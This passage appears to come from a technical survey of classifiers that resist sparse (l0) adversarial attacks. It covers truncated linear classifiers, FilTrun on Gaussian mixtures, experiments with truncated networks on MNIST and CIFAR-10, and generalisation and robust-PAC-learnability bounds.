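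Vilucchio and colleagues cover l_p attacks with p above 1, which excludes both l1 and l0. By analogy, the natural penalty for sparse attacks on a bounded domain is T_k(w), which discourages large individual weights rather than a large total. Dekel and Shamir's limit on the size of each weight has a similar effect, because if no |wᵢ| exceeds C, then T_k(w) is at most kC. Both approaches need a limit on how far each coordinate can move, since without one, no penalty on the weights of an ordinary linear classifier can help.

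## Truncated classifiers and what is achievable on Gaussian data

A truncated classifier drops the most extreme terms from a linear classifier's sum so that one extreme coordinate cannot outweigh all the others. When the data follow a known Gaussian distribution and the inputs have enough coordinates, truncation can bring the robust error close to the lowest any classifier can reach.

### The truncated inner product

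For weights w and an input x, the k-truncated inner product ⟨w, x⟩ₖ is the sum of the d products wᵢxᵢ, leaving out the k largest and the k smallest, where k < d/2. A truncated linear classifier outputs the sign of this sum. When k = 0, it is an ordinary linear classifier.

Suppose the products are −2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 8, and k = 1. The plain sum is 15, and the truncated sum, which drops −2 and 8, is 9. An attacker who may change one coordinate can lower the plain sum without limit by making one product hugely negative. The attacker's best move against the truncated sum is to do this to the 8. The truncated sum then drops the new value as the smallest product and the 3 as the largest, which leaves −2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 4. No change to a single coordinate can lower it further.

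The same reasoning works for any k if no weight is zero. The attacker makes the k largest products very negative, and truncation then leaves the sum of the d − 2k smallest original products. The damage therefore depends on the clean input and not on how far the attacker moves a coordinate. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, prove a simpler but looser bound. If M is the largest |wᵢxᵢ| on the clean input, the truncated sum after the attack differs from the plain sum before it by at most 8kM. In the example this bound is 64, while the largest possible difference is 15 − 4 = 11.

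The truncated inner product is based on the trimmed mean from robust statistics, which drops the k largest and k smallest observations and averages the rest so that a few outliers cannot ruin the estimate. If every weight is 1, the truncated inner product is the trimmed mean multiplied by d − 2k, so the two have the same sign. With unequal weights, the classifier ranks the weighted inputs rather than the raw inputs, so an outlier on a coordinate with a small weight may stay in the sum.

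### FilTrun

Delgosha and colleagues study a Gaussian mixture model that generalises the one used by Schmidt and colleagues. The input is yμ plus Gaussian noise, which can have any covariance matrix Σ. The attacker can change up to k coordinates of the input to any real values. The optimal robust error R*(k) is the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of μ and Σ.

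The analysis is simplest when Σ is diagonal, so the noise is independent across coordinates. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the noise in coordinate i, and sᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ that coordinate's signal-to-noise ratio. Without an attack, the best classifier is linear and has error Φ̄(‖s‖₂), where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Delgosha and colleagues set ‖s‖₂ to 1, so the clean error is Φ̄(1), or about 15.9%, whatever the dimension.

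Their algorithm, FilTrun, combines filtration with truncation:

1. Choose a set F of coordinates to keep and discard the others.
2. Compute the weights that would be best for the coordinates in F without an attack.
3. Answer with the sign of the k-truncated inner product of these weights and the kept coordinates.

For diagonal Σ, they prove that its robust error is at most

1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄( ‖s_F‖₂ − 16k √(2 log d) · max|sᵢ| / ‖s_F‖₂ )

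where s_F contains the ratios of the kept coordinates and the maximum runs over F. The proof uses the 8kM bound. An attack on a positive example can succeed only if the plain inner product was already below 8kM. That inner product is Gaussian, and M is unlikely to exceed 2√(2 log d) times the largest |sᵢ|. The first term of the bound covers the small chance that it does.

Discarding a strong coordinate lowers ‖s_F‖₂, the information available to the classifier, but it may also lower the largest |sᵢ|, which determines how much damage each change can do. Delgosha and colleagues illustrate this with one coordinate of strength d^(−1/3) and all others of strength about d^(−1/2). Under their bound, the classifier can neutralise budgets up to d^(1/3−ε), for any small ε, if it keeps the strong coordinate, and up to d^(1/2−ε) if it discards it. This difference is an artefact of the bound, because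 the exact worst case removes the 2k largest products, and only one of those can belong to the strong coordinate. The classifier would therefore withstand budgets up to d^(1/2−ε) even if it kept the strong coordinate.

The filter matters when many coordinates are strong. Suppose √d coordinates share half of the squared signal equally and the others share the rest, so |sᵢ| is about 0.7d^(−1/4) for each strong coordinate. If k grows faster than d^(1/4) but more slowly than √d, nearly all of the 2k largest products come from the strong group. Their sum grows without limit, and the unfiltered classifier fails. FilTrun can discard the whole group and classify from the other coordinates, with an error that approaches Φ̄(√½), or 24%.

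### When the attack matters and when it wins

To show that no classifier can do much better, Delgosha and colleagues construct an attack that erases information about the label. The attacker picks a set A of coordinates. If a coordinate xᵢ in A favours the true label, the attacker replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1 with probability 1 − exp(−2|μᵢxᵢ|/σᵢ²), so values that strongly favour the label are the most likely to be replaced. Otherwise, the attacker leaves it unchanged. Each coordinate in A then has the same distribution under both labels, so the classifier can learn nothing from it.

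The attacker changes coordinate i with probability at most 0.8|sᵢ|, so weak coordinates rarely need changing. With a budget of log d times the sum of |sᵢ| over A, the attacker runs out of changes with probability at most 1/log d. At that budget, every classifier has robust error of at least

Φ̄(‖s outside A‖₂) − 1/log d

If all coordinates are equally informative, each sᵢ is 1/√d. FilTrun then keeps them all, and its error approaches the clean error of 15.9% as long as k grows more slowly than √(d/log d). Once k reaches √d · log d, no classifier does better than guessing in the limit. For a budget of k = d^α, the attack therefore has no effect in the limit when α is below 1/2 and reduces every classifier to guessing when α is above 1/2.

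These limits can mislead at realistic sizes. With a million coordinates and k = 1, the upper bound on FilTrun's error is 37%, and with k = 10 it is 63%, worse than guessing. The term 1/√(2 log d) alone stays above 5% until d exceeds 10⁸⁶. The exact worst case, in which the score loses its 2k largest products, gives more useful figures for the equal-signal example:

| Budget k | Robust error, d = 10,000 | Robust error, d = 1,000,000 |
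|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 18% | 16% |
| 10 | 36% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 40% |

At d = 10,000 the truncated classifier becomes worse than guessing at a budget of about 17, well below √d = 100. The erasing attack needs about 80 changes on average. For budgets between about 17 and 80, the results do not show whether a different classifier would do better.

For unequal signals, let S(c) be the sum of |sᵢ| over the strongest coordinates, taken in order until they hold a share c² of the squared signal. FilTrun has an error of about Φ̄(√(1 − c²)) at a budget of S(c)/log d, and no classifier can do much better than this at a budget of S(c) · log d. The budgets in the upper and lower bounds are therefore the same power of d, but they differ by a factor of (log d)², which is about 190 for a million coordinates.

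In the earlier example with √d strong coordinates, the optimal error rises in two steps, from 15.9% to 24% at a budget of about d^(1/4) and to 50% at about √d. Delgosha and colleagues also give an example in which it rises smoothly, where they divide the coordinates into blocks that double in size and give each block the same share of the squared signal. By their theorem, the error at k = d^α is then Φ̄(√(1 − 2α)) for α up to 1/2, although the paper prints this formula without the square root. In such cases robustness reduces clean accuracy because the classifier has to ignore informative coordinates, whereas in the equal-signal case this loss vanishes in the limit.

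For diagonal Gaussian problems of this kind, no classifier is robust to an attack budget that grows faster than √d, up to logarithmic factors. This limit depends on holding the clean error fixed, which makes the average coordinate less informative as d grows. If every coordinate had the same signal-to-noise ratio at every d, the erasing attack would need to change a number of coordinates proportional to d. The √d threshold is therefore not a general rule for photographs or malware.

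When the noise is correlated, the coordinates left after an attacker erases one may be used to infer the noise in the erased coordinate, so the argument for independent coordinates no longer applies. The general lower bound multiplies the attacker's budget by 1/√ζ, where ζ is the smallest eigenvalue of the noise's correlation matrix. If the coordinates come in pairs with correlation 0.99, ζ is 0.01 and the budget is ten times larger. The upper bound has a different factor, and Delgosha and colleagues do not close the gap between the two bounds.

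### Noise that is not Gaussian

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, extend the equal-signal result to other kinds of noise. Each coordinate is xᵢ = yμ + zᵢ, where the zᵢ are independent draws from a known density q and μ = c/√d for a constant c > 0. Their classifier computes for each coordinate the log-likelihood ratio

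log [ q(xᵢ − μ) / q(xᵢ + μ) ]

which measures how strongly the coordinate favours +1 over −1. It then drops the k largest and k smallest ratios and answers with the sign of the sum of the rest. For Gaussian noise the ratio is proportional to xᵢ, and the rule becomes the truncated inner product with equal weights.

Without an attack, the best error approaches Φ̄(c√I), where I is the Fisher information of the noise, the average of (q′/q)². The threshold is again √d. If k = d^α, the truncated classifier reaches the clean error in the limit when α is below 1/2, and no classifier beats guessing when α is above 1/2. In the latter case, the attacker pairs draws from the two classes so that they coincide as often as possible, and changes a coordinate only when they differ. Each pair differs with probability on the order of 1/√d, so about √d changes are enough.

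The theorem requires q to be positive everywhere and three times continuously differentiable, and it limits how fast the derivatives of log q can grow. Delgosha and colleagues show that these conditions hold for every density of the form exp(polynomial) where the polynomial has even degree and a negative leading coefficient, which includes the normal distribution. Laplace noise does not meet them, because its density has a kink at zero. The model is narrower than the Gaussian one in that every coordinate has the same signal and the same noise, which is also why the classifier needs no filter.

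### Optimised weights instead of a filter

With correlated noise, choosing FilTrun's set F means searching over the 2^d subsets of the coordinates. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, avoid the separate filter. They keep the truncation and choose the weights w that minimise the robust error of the truncated classifier. A weight of zero has much the same effect as discarding the coordinate, so optimising the weights can replace the filter.

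The proof for diagonal Σ constructs one set of weights, with zeros on the strongest coordinates and the clean weights elsewhere, and shows that its robust error is close to optimal. The best weights do at least as well, so the largest budget the best truncated classifier tolerates at a given error is, in the limit, the same power of d as the largest budget any classifier tolerates.

The guarantee is again weak for finite d. It covers attack budgets only up to a fraction 1/(16 log² d) of the optimal budget, and it allows the truncated classifier's error to be higher by 1/log d + √(2/log d). For a million coordinates this allowance is about 45 percentage points, which exceeds the gap between the clean error of 15.9% and the 50% error of guessing, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size. It becomes informative at about seven billion coordinates. The theorem also assumes that the best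 weights are known and gives no method for finding them. Beliaev and colleagues propose adversarial training as a practical substitute.

### Experiments with truncated networks

They tested this on two neural networks. The first has five fully connected layers and classifies MNIST digits. In the truncated version, every unit in the first layer drops the 10 largest and 10 smallest of its 784 products. The second is VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with truncation before its first layer. The theory doesn't cover the second design, which they describe as heuristic.

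For adversarial training they used Sparse-RS, the random-search attack, with a budget of 10 pixels and 300 queries per image. Every 25 epochs they attacked the current network afresh and added the successful examples to the training data. To approximate an attacker with no limit on pixel values, they let changed pixels lie far outside the normal range, up to 100 times its size. After adversarial training, Sparse-RS with 5,000 queries gave these results:

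| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, k = 3 | Robust accuracy, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 98.02% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.73% | 92.97% | 58.79% |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 87.68% | 39.65% | 26.36% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.27% | 67.77% | 53.13% |

On MNIST, Beliaev and colleagues also tested the networks without adversarial training. The plain network failed at a budget of one pixel, with or without adversarial training. Truncation alone gave some robustness, but none at budgets of 13 or more pixels, even when they raised the truncation level to match the budget. Combining truncation with adversarial training gave substantially better results. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave the plain network some robustness, and adding truncation raised it by about 27 percentage points at both budgets. They report no Sparse-RS results for a truncated CIFAR-10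 network without adversarial training, so the effect of truncation alone on that dataset is unknown.

A second test used the Pointwise Attack, which adds random black and white pixels until the network errs and then restores as many as it can. On MNIST, when pixel values could lie far outside the normal range, the median number of changed pixels the attack needed rose from 1 for the plain network to 17 for the truncated one. When values had to stay within the normal range, the median rose only from 13 to 21, so much of the benefit on MNIST comes from attacks using pixel values that no real image contains. On CIFAR-10 the benefit remained large within the normal range, where the median rose from 3 to 17. Randomised ablation, which classifies many copies of an image with most pixels hidden and takes a vote, had a reported median of 31 on MNIST within the normal range, better than truncation's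 21.

Truncation reduced clean accuracy only slightly but slowed training. An epoch on MNIST took about 30 seconds instead of half a second, mostly because the truncated layer could not use the software's fast matrix multiplication. For VGG-19, the time per epoch rose from about 13 seconds to 32.

In the 2024 journal version, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues simplify the design so that it fits any network. The classifier multiplies the input elementwise by a single learned weight vector, sets the k largest and k smallest products to zero, and passes the rest on without summing them. With x = (1, −1, 2), w = (3, −2, −1) and k = 1, the products are (3, 2, −2) and the network receives (0, 2, 0). This preserves the layout of the image, which convolutional layers need. They also renew the adversarial examples every epoch.

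These are all early results against older attacks. In the 2022 tests, the truncated MNIST network's accuracy at k = 8 fell from 85.94% with 300 queries to 58.79% with 5,000, and a longer search might well have lowered it further. Sparse-AutoAttack runs Sparse-RS for 10,000 iterations and adds two gradient-based attacks. Zhong and Liu used it on networks trained against l-infinity, l2, l1 and sparse attacks, but not on truncated networks, and there appears to be no published test of a truncated network against it.

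### Known distributions and finite samples

The optimality results all assume that the designer knows the distribution. FilTrun takes μ and Σ as inputs, the classifier for general noise needs q and μ, and Beliaev and colleagues' theorem is about the weights that minimise the true robust error. In practice a developer has only a sample, so in 2024 Delgosha and colleagues studied truncated classifiers trained on examples.

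In the equal-signal model, having to estimate μ can raise the clean error substantially. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and a learner estimates each μᵢ by averaging yxᵢ over n examples. The estimate has a standard error of 1/√n and the signal is 1/√d, so with fewer than d examples the noise in each weight is larger than the signal. A linear classifier with these weights has a clean error of about Φ̄(1/√(1 + d/n)). For d = 10,000 this is 38% with 1,000 examples and 24% with 10,000, compared with 15.9% when μ is known. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, a single example was enough for clean accuracy because the total signal grew with d. Here the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d even without an attack, unless it knows in advance that the signals are equal.

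## A generalisation bound for truncated classifiers

Delgosha and colleagues removed the assumption of a known distribution in a paper first presented in 2023 and expanded in 2024. Their theorem bounds how much worse a truncated classifier trained on n examples can perform than the best truncated classifier, for any data distribution. The theorem requires a very large number of examples, and at all but the smallest budgets, much of that number comes from how the proof counts classifiers rather than from the attack.

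### The theorem

The class contains one classifier for each weight vector w in ℝ^d. It answers with the sign of the k-truncated inner product ⟨w, x⟩ₖ, and a score of zero counts as +1. The truncation level k equals the attacker's budget, and the attacker may set the changed coordinates to any real numbers. Adversarial training here means RERM: ŵ is a weight vector with the lowest robust error on the n training examples, while w* has the lowest robust error on the distribution itself. If 0 < k < d/2 and n > d + 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

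R(ŵ) ≤ R(w*) + c √( d log(enm/d) / n ) + 5 √( 2 log(8/δ) / n )

with m = C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, e is 2.718…, and the logarithms are natural. c is a universal constant in the theorem, and its value in the proof is 2√(2 + 2 log 2), about 3.7. The last term is needed for the bound to hold with high probability. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.07.

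For fixed d and k, the middle term shrinks like √(log n / n), so the robust error of adversarial training approaches R(w*), the best among truncated linear classifiers, as n grows. This class is therefore robustly PAC learnable by a proper learner, which a finite VC dimension alone does not guarantee. On some Gaussian data R(w*) is close to the best robust error of any classifier, but on other data it may be high.

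The class has no intercept. Delgosha and colleagues treat this as harmless because one can add a coordinate that always equals 1. The added coordinate is not quite equivalent to an intercept, since the attacker may change it and truncation may drop its product with its weight.

### Coding a truncated sum with ordinary sums

The proof requires counting the patterns of robust errors that the class can produce on n labelled examples. For ordinary linear classifiers without an intercept, Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings to (en/d)^d. The lemma does not apply directly to truncated classifiers, because the coordinates that truncation drops depend on both w and x. The truncated product is also not linear in x. With w = (1, 1, 1) and k = 1, the inputs (10, 9, −100) and (−100, 1, 2) score 9 and 1, but their sum scores −90 rather than 10.

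Delgosha and colleagues get around this by listing enough ordinary inner products to determine the sign of the truncated one. Their example has d = 4, k = 1, w = (−5, −4, −1, 1) and x = (1, −1, 2, −3), so the products wᵢxᵢ are −5, 4, −2 and −3. For each pair of coordinates, the list contains a comparison and a sum:

| Coordinates | Larger product | Sum of the two products | Sign of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
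| 1 and 2 | 2 | −1 | − |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | −7 | − |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | −8 | − |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | + |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | + |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | −5 | − |

The comparisons order the coordinates 1, 4, 3, 2, from smallest product to largest. Truncation therefore drops coordinates 1 and 2 and keeps 3 and 4. The last row shows that the sum over these two is negative, so the classifier outputs −1.

Every entry in the list is the sign of an inner product. Comparing wₐxₐ with w_b x_b means taking the sign of wₐxₐ − w_b x_b. This difference is the inner product of w with a copy of x that keeps coordinate a, flips the sign of coordinate b and sets the rest to zero. A sum over a subset is the inner product of w with a copy of x that is zero outside the subset. In general there are C(d, 2) comparisons and C(d, 2k) subsets of size d − 2k, the number of coordinates left after truncation, so each example has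 m = C(d, 2) + C(d, 2k) signs.

A sample of n examples thus turns into nm vectors in ℝ^d, and Sauer's lemma allows at most

(enm/d)^d

patterns of signs on them. Each pattern fixes how the classifier labels all n examples, so the truncated class has at most this many labellings.

The 2023 conference version by Delgosha and colleagues has the same theorem with m outside the logarithm, so the middle term is c√(d·m·log(en/d)/n). This form comes from allowing (en/d)^d patterns for each of the m inner products separately and multiplying. The 2024 count is much smaller because the same w determines all nm signs. For d = 784, k = 10 and n = 60,000, the square root is about 10¹⁹ in the conference version and 1.1 in the 2024 version.

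### Adding the attacker

As before, the worst attack on a positive example lowers the score to S_low, the sum of the d − 2k smallest original products. The worst attack on a negative example raises it to S_high, the sum of the d − 2k largest. In the example with d = 4, S_low is −5 − 3 = −8 and S_high is −2 + 4 = 2. The clean score is −5, so the classifier is right if the true label is −1. But an attacker who changes the first coordinate from 1 to −100 raises its product to 500. Truncation then drops the 500 and the −3, which leaves a score of 2, and the classifier wrongly predicts +1.

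No attack on at most k coordinates does better. Among the k + i smallest products after the attack, at least i belong to unchanged coordinates, so the (k + i)th smallest product after the attack is at least the ith smallest before it. Summing over i from 1 to d − 2k shows that the truncated score cannot fall below S_low. The argument for S_high is the same with the order reversed.

Delgosha and colleagues then split the robust loss into two conditions. The classifier fails on an example if it misclassifies the clean input or if S_low and S_high have different signs. The clean score, S_low and S_high are all sums over d − 2k coordinates chosen by rank, so the same m signs determine all three. The limit of (enm/d)^d therefore still holds with an attacker.

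Zero weights need separate treatment because changing a coordinate with zero weight doesn't change its product. For example, with k = 1, w = (1, 1, 0, 0) and an input whose first two coordinates are −1 and −2, the formula gives S_low = −3, but the attacker cannot get below −2. Delgosha and colleagues prove that the formula still correctly determines whether an attack can change the classifier's output, provided more than k weights are nonzero. With k or fewer nonzero weights, truncation leaves only zeros, so the score is zero and the classifier outputs +1 on every input. Together, these weight vectors add one pattern, which raises the limit to 1 + (enm/d)^d. The theorem then follows from this limit by the standard Rademacher argument.

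### Replacement becomes deletion

Although the paper does not say so, the formula for the worst attack implies that truncation converts arbitrary replacement into a weaker attack, Globerson and Roweis's feature deletion, with twice the budget. S_low is an ordinary linear score after deletion of the 2k coordinates that contribute most to it. If more than k weights are nonzero, a truncated classifier therefore fails under k arbitrary replacements on exactly the examples where the plain linear classifier with the same weights fails under up to 2k deletions. In the example with label −1, deleting coordinates 1 and 4 leaves a plain score of 2, the same score that the replacement attack produced.

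On a positive example, the worst-case margin is the minimum of C(d, 2k) sums, each linear in w, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The same holds for negative examples with the signs reversed. So replacing the count of errors with the hinge loss makes the training problem convex, even though the l0 ball is not. Globerson and Roweis's quadratic program with K = 2k minimises an upper bound on the truncated classifier's robust training error.

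### The bound in numbers

MNIST has d = 784 pixels and n = 60,000 training images. For a binary problem of this size with k = 10, C(784, 20) is about 2.5 × 10³⁹, and log(enm/d) is about 96. The square root in the theorem is then

√(784 × 96 / 60,000) ≈ 1.1

before multiplication by c. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the theorem says nothing about this case. To bring the square root down to 0.1 would take about 8 million examples, and with c = 3.7 the middle term would need about 110 million to reach 0.1.

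The bound is large partly because of a loose constant. Mohri's inequality for ordinary classification also applies to patterns of robust errors, and it replaces 3.7 with √2. The middle term for the MNIST-sized problem is then about 1.6, which is still uninformative.

The theorem is more useful for data with few coordinates. For a table with 20 columns, a budget of 2 and 60,000 rows, the square root is 0.076. Multiplying by the constant √2 gives about 0.11, so adversarial training comes within 0.11, plus a small confidence term, of the best robust error in the class.

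### Does the number of examples really grow with k?

According to the theorem, a larger budget k calls for more examples while k is small compared with d, because log C(d, 2k) then grows roughly like 2k log(d/k). But C(d, 2k) peaks at k = d/4 and then falls, so with 784 coordinates the bound is the same for k = 391 as for k = 1. This suggests that the dependence on k comes from the method of counting.

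Counting in two stages removes it. The following derivation is new and unpublished, but each step uses only Sauer's lemma and the formula for the worst attack. Fix n labelled examples.

1. Count the orderings. Each example needs d(d − 1)/2 comparisons, so n·d(d − 1)/2 ordinary inner products determine the order of the products in every example. By Sauer's lemma, the signs of these inner products form at most (en(d − 1)/2)^d patterns as w varies.
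2. Fix one of these patterns and count the errors. The order now determines which coordinates make up S_low and S_high in each example. A positive example fails exactly when S_low is below zero, and a negative one exactly when S_high is zero or more. Each example therefore needs the sign of only one ordinary inner product, and there are at most (en/d)^d patterns.

The second step relies on the clean score always lying between S_low and S_high. If S_low is at least zero, for instance, the clean score is too, so a positive example is safe both before and after the attack. Multiplying the two numbers and adding one pattern for weight vectors with k or fewer nonzero entries gives at most

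1 + ( e²n²(d − 1) / 2d )^d

patterns. The logarithm is about d(2 log n + 1.3), and k does not appear in it. The published count is larger because it reserves a sign for every set of coordinates that might survive truncation, although the comparisons have already identified the set that does.

For 784 coordinates and 60,000 examples, the two counts give these values for the square root, before any constant:

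| Budget k | Published count | Two-stage count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 0.55 |
| 196 | 2.67 | 0.55 |

The published count is slightly better at k = 1 and for the table with 20 columns. The two-stage count is better once m exceeds en(d − 1)/2, which is about 64 million in the MNIST-sized case. Even with the two-stage count, the bound for that case is still too loose to be useful. With the constant √2, the middle term is 0.78, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5 million examples. But if k is a fixed fraction of d, the number of examples needed grows as d times a logarithm with the two-stage bound, rather than as d² with the published one.

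The technique has precedents. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) divides the space of a network's parameters into regions, layer by layer, so that within each region the output on each training input is a fixed polynomial in the parameters. It then counts the possible signs region by region. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (2019) proves general guarantees for algorithms whose performance is a piecewise-structured function of their parameters, and the worst-case score of a truncated classifier has this form. A 1995 theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum, which Bartlett and colleagues quote, limits the VC dimension of any class that a formula with s polynomial inequalities can describe. The limit grows with log s, so applying the theorem to the m signs gives the same dependence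 on log m as the published count.

### How much lower the count could go

A lemma of Bartlett and colleagues turns counts like these into a VC dimension. For the robust loss of truncated classifiers, the two-stage count gives a dimension of at most

1 + 2d log₂(2r log₂ r), with r = √2·e·d

which is about 25,000 for d = 784 and grows like d log d.

The dimension is also at least d for any budget, as shown by the d inputs that have a single 1 and are otherwise zero, all labelled +1. If the weight on the coordinate with the 1 is +1, S_low is zero, which counts as correct. If the weight is −1, S_low is −1 and the attacker succeeds. Choosing the sign of each weight can therefore produce any pattern of robust errors on these d examples. This means that no bound that holds for all weight vectors and all distributions at once can shrink faster than √(d/n), up to a constant. The two-stage count is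 within a logarithmic factor of that, so the dependence on k is an artefact for this kind of bound.

A particular learner might still need fewer examples, because in this construction it could make every weight positive. Delgosha and colleagues give no lower bound on the number of examples. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) notes that the upper bound on Rademacher complexity does have a matching lower bound for norm-limited linear classifiers under l_p attacks. The VC dimension of the class does not automatically give a lower bound either. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out that if the attacker can substitute any input, even a class of infinite VC dimension is trivial to learn.

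Dividing the coordinates into blocks of 2k + 1 gives a modest lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn truncated classifiers. For each block, consider the input that is 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere. If all the weights in the block have the sign of that input's label, the score still has the right sign after any k changes and the truncation. So for every labelling of these inputs, some weight vector makes no robust errors. Learning the class is therefore at least as hard as learning an arbitrary labelling of ⌊d/(2k + 1)⌋ points, which by classical results takes a number of examples proportional to d/((2k + 1)ε²) if the labels are noisy. For 784 pixels and k = 10, there are 37 such points.

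The lower bound, roughly d/k, is far below the upper bound, roughly d log d. The lower bound also falls as k grows, the opposite of what the published theorem suggests. A stronger attacker leaves fewer classifiers worth distinguishing, so a larger k could conceivably reduce the number of examples needed while raising the best achievable error.

### The same count under dense attacks

Ordinary linear classifiers do not need this analysis when the attack is dense. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that the VC dimension of their robust loss under any bounded l_p attack with p ≥ 1 is d + 1, the same as without an attack. A linear classifier resists such an attack if the input lies on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it. If the weights are rescaled to have dual norm 1, the signed distance to the boundary is linear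 in the weights and the intercept, so counting robust errors means comparing linear functions with a fixed threshold.

Under a sparse attack with unlimited values, the dimension for ordinary linear classifiers falls to 1. On every example, the attacker defeats any classifier that has a nonzero weight, so the only other patterns of errors come from the two constant classifiers. The class is easy to learn because none of its classifiers is useful under this attack. Truncation makes it possible to resist the attack, but the worst-case score is then only piecewise linear in the weights, so the proof has to count orderings.

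A small VC dimension for the truncated class would not have been enough to prove the theorem, because the robust loss can have a much larger one. Cullina and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 whose robust loss has VC dimension at least d under an l-infinity attack. For each point of the integer grid, their class contains a classifier that outputs +1 only at that point. An attacker who may move each coordinate by up to 1 can change this classifier's output anywhere in a cube around the point, and the cubes overlap in enough ways to produce all 2^d patterns of errors on d suitable examples.

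### What the theorem assumes

The assumption of a perfect training attack is strong for deep networks, but it is easy to satisfy for truncated linear classifiers because the trainer only has to sort the d products and add up d − 2k of them. The gap between the training attack and the worst attack, which was very large for the network trained with a one-step attack, is therefore zero here. If the attacker has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula overstates the damage, so the guarantee is still a valid upper bound on R(ŵ) but a pessimistic one.

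Finding ŵ is harder because it requires minimising a count of errors exactly, and Cullina and colleagues observe that this loss rules out an efficient implementation. If training ends with a robust training error that is γ above the minimum, the bound on R(ŵ) rises by γ. A developer can also avoid the comparison with w*, because the underlying inequality holds for every weight vector simultaneously. They can take the weights that training produced, compute their exact robust training error by sorting, and add the complexity and confidence terms.

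Matching the truncation to the attacker's budget matters more. If inputs can take any value, an attacker who can change k + 1 coordinates can make k + 1 products very negative, and truncation drops only k of them. The attacker can then lower the score without limit, so every classifier with more than k nonzero weights fails on every positive example and, by the reverse attack, on every negative one. Underestimating the budget by one coordinate therefore loses the whole guarantee. Overestimating is safer, because when the attacker changes fewer coordinates than truncation allows for, the worst-case score is still a sum over coordinates chosen by rank, and the two-stage count still applies unchanged.

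The theorem covers only linear classifiers, while the experiments of Beliaev and colleagues used truncation in the first layer of a neural network. Part of the argument would carry over to such networks. With many truncated units, one can still count the orderings for each unit and then the signs in the later layers, much as Bartlett and colleagues do. But the attacker has to choose one set of k coordinates that affects all the units at once, and the best choice for one unit may be a poor choice for another, so no formula like S_low is available.

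*Bridging the Gap* (2024) instead gives a norm-based bound on the robust generalisation gap of deep networks. The bound allows any perturbation set and has the same form as a standard bound for clean data, except that it uses the norm of the perturbed inputs in place of the norm of the training inputs. If the attacker can set coordinates to any real value, this norm has no upper limit and the bound is vacuous. If coordinates stay between 0 and 1, changing k of them adds at most k to the squared l2 norm of an input, so a sparse attack with a small budget has little effect on this part of the bound.

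### Later results for arbitrary attacks

Two papers from 2026 bear on the theorem, although neither concerns truncation or sparse attacks in particular. Montasser and, a month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, studied learners that run RERM on many subsamples and take a vote. For any class of VC dimension v and any perturbation set, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner satisfies

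R ≤ R* + C ( √( R*(v + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (v + log(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R* is the lowest robust error in the class and C is a universal constant. Here v is the ordinary VC dimension, without an attacker. The two-stage count also limits the number of clean labellings, so v for truncated classifiers is at most of order d log d at every budget. This confirms by a different route that k need not enter the sample size.

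Their result is most valuable for classes in which a single run of RERM can fail. Truncated classifiers are not such a class, so voting improves the bound by at most logarithmic factors in the worst case. The bound does improve on the 2024 theorem when R* is close to zero, because the excess error then falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. But standard refinements of the uniform bound give a single RERM nearly the same rate, since the robust loss has a finite VC dimension. The vote's output is also, in general, no longer a truncated linear classifier, so the sorting formula for its worst-case attack no longer applies.

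## Learnability when the attacker's perturbation set is arbitrary

RERM works for truncated linear classifiers because their robust loss has a finite VC dimension. Many other classes lack this property, even when their ordinary VC dimension v is small. A more general theory covers every class with finite v and every perturbation set, including the l0 ball.

### A class on which adversarial training fails

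Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails, including RERM. A small version of the construction uses 300 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at 100 isolated points, where it outputs −1. These points lie in the perturbation sets of 100 different inputs, one in each set, and none is itself one of the 300 inputs. The class contains one classifier for every choice of 100 inputs from the 300, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same point.

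The VC dimension is at most 1 because no pair of points can receive all four labellings. If some classifier outputs −1 at both points, then every other classifier outputs +1 at both, so no classifier gives the two points different labels. If no classifier outputs −1 at both, that labelling is missing.

Suppose that the data consist of 200 of the 300 inputs, all equally likely and all labelled +1. Every classifier is right on clean data. One classifier has all its exceptional points near the other 100 inputs, so its robust error is zero. But a learner with 100 training examples has seen at most 100 of the 200 inputs. RERM returns a classifier with no exceptional points near the training examples, so its 100 exceptional points all lie near unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs belong to the data, and the learner cannot tell which. Averaged over the possible choices of the 200 inputs,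 the robust error is therefore at least 25%, although the robust error on the training sample is zero. Proper learners that do not use RERM do no better.

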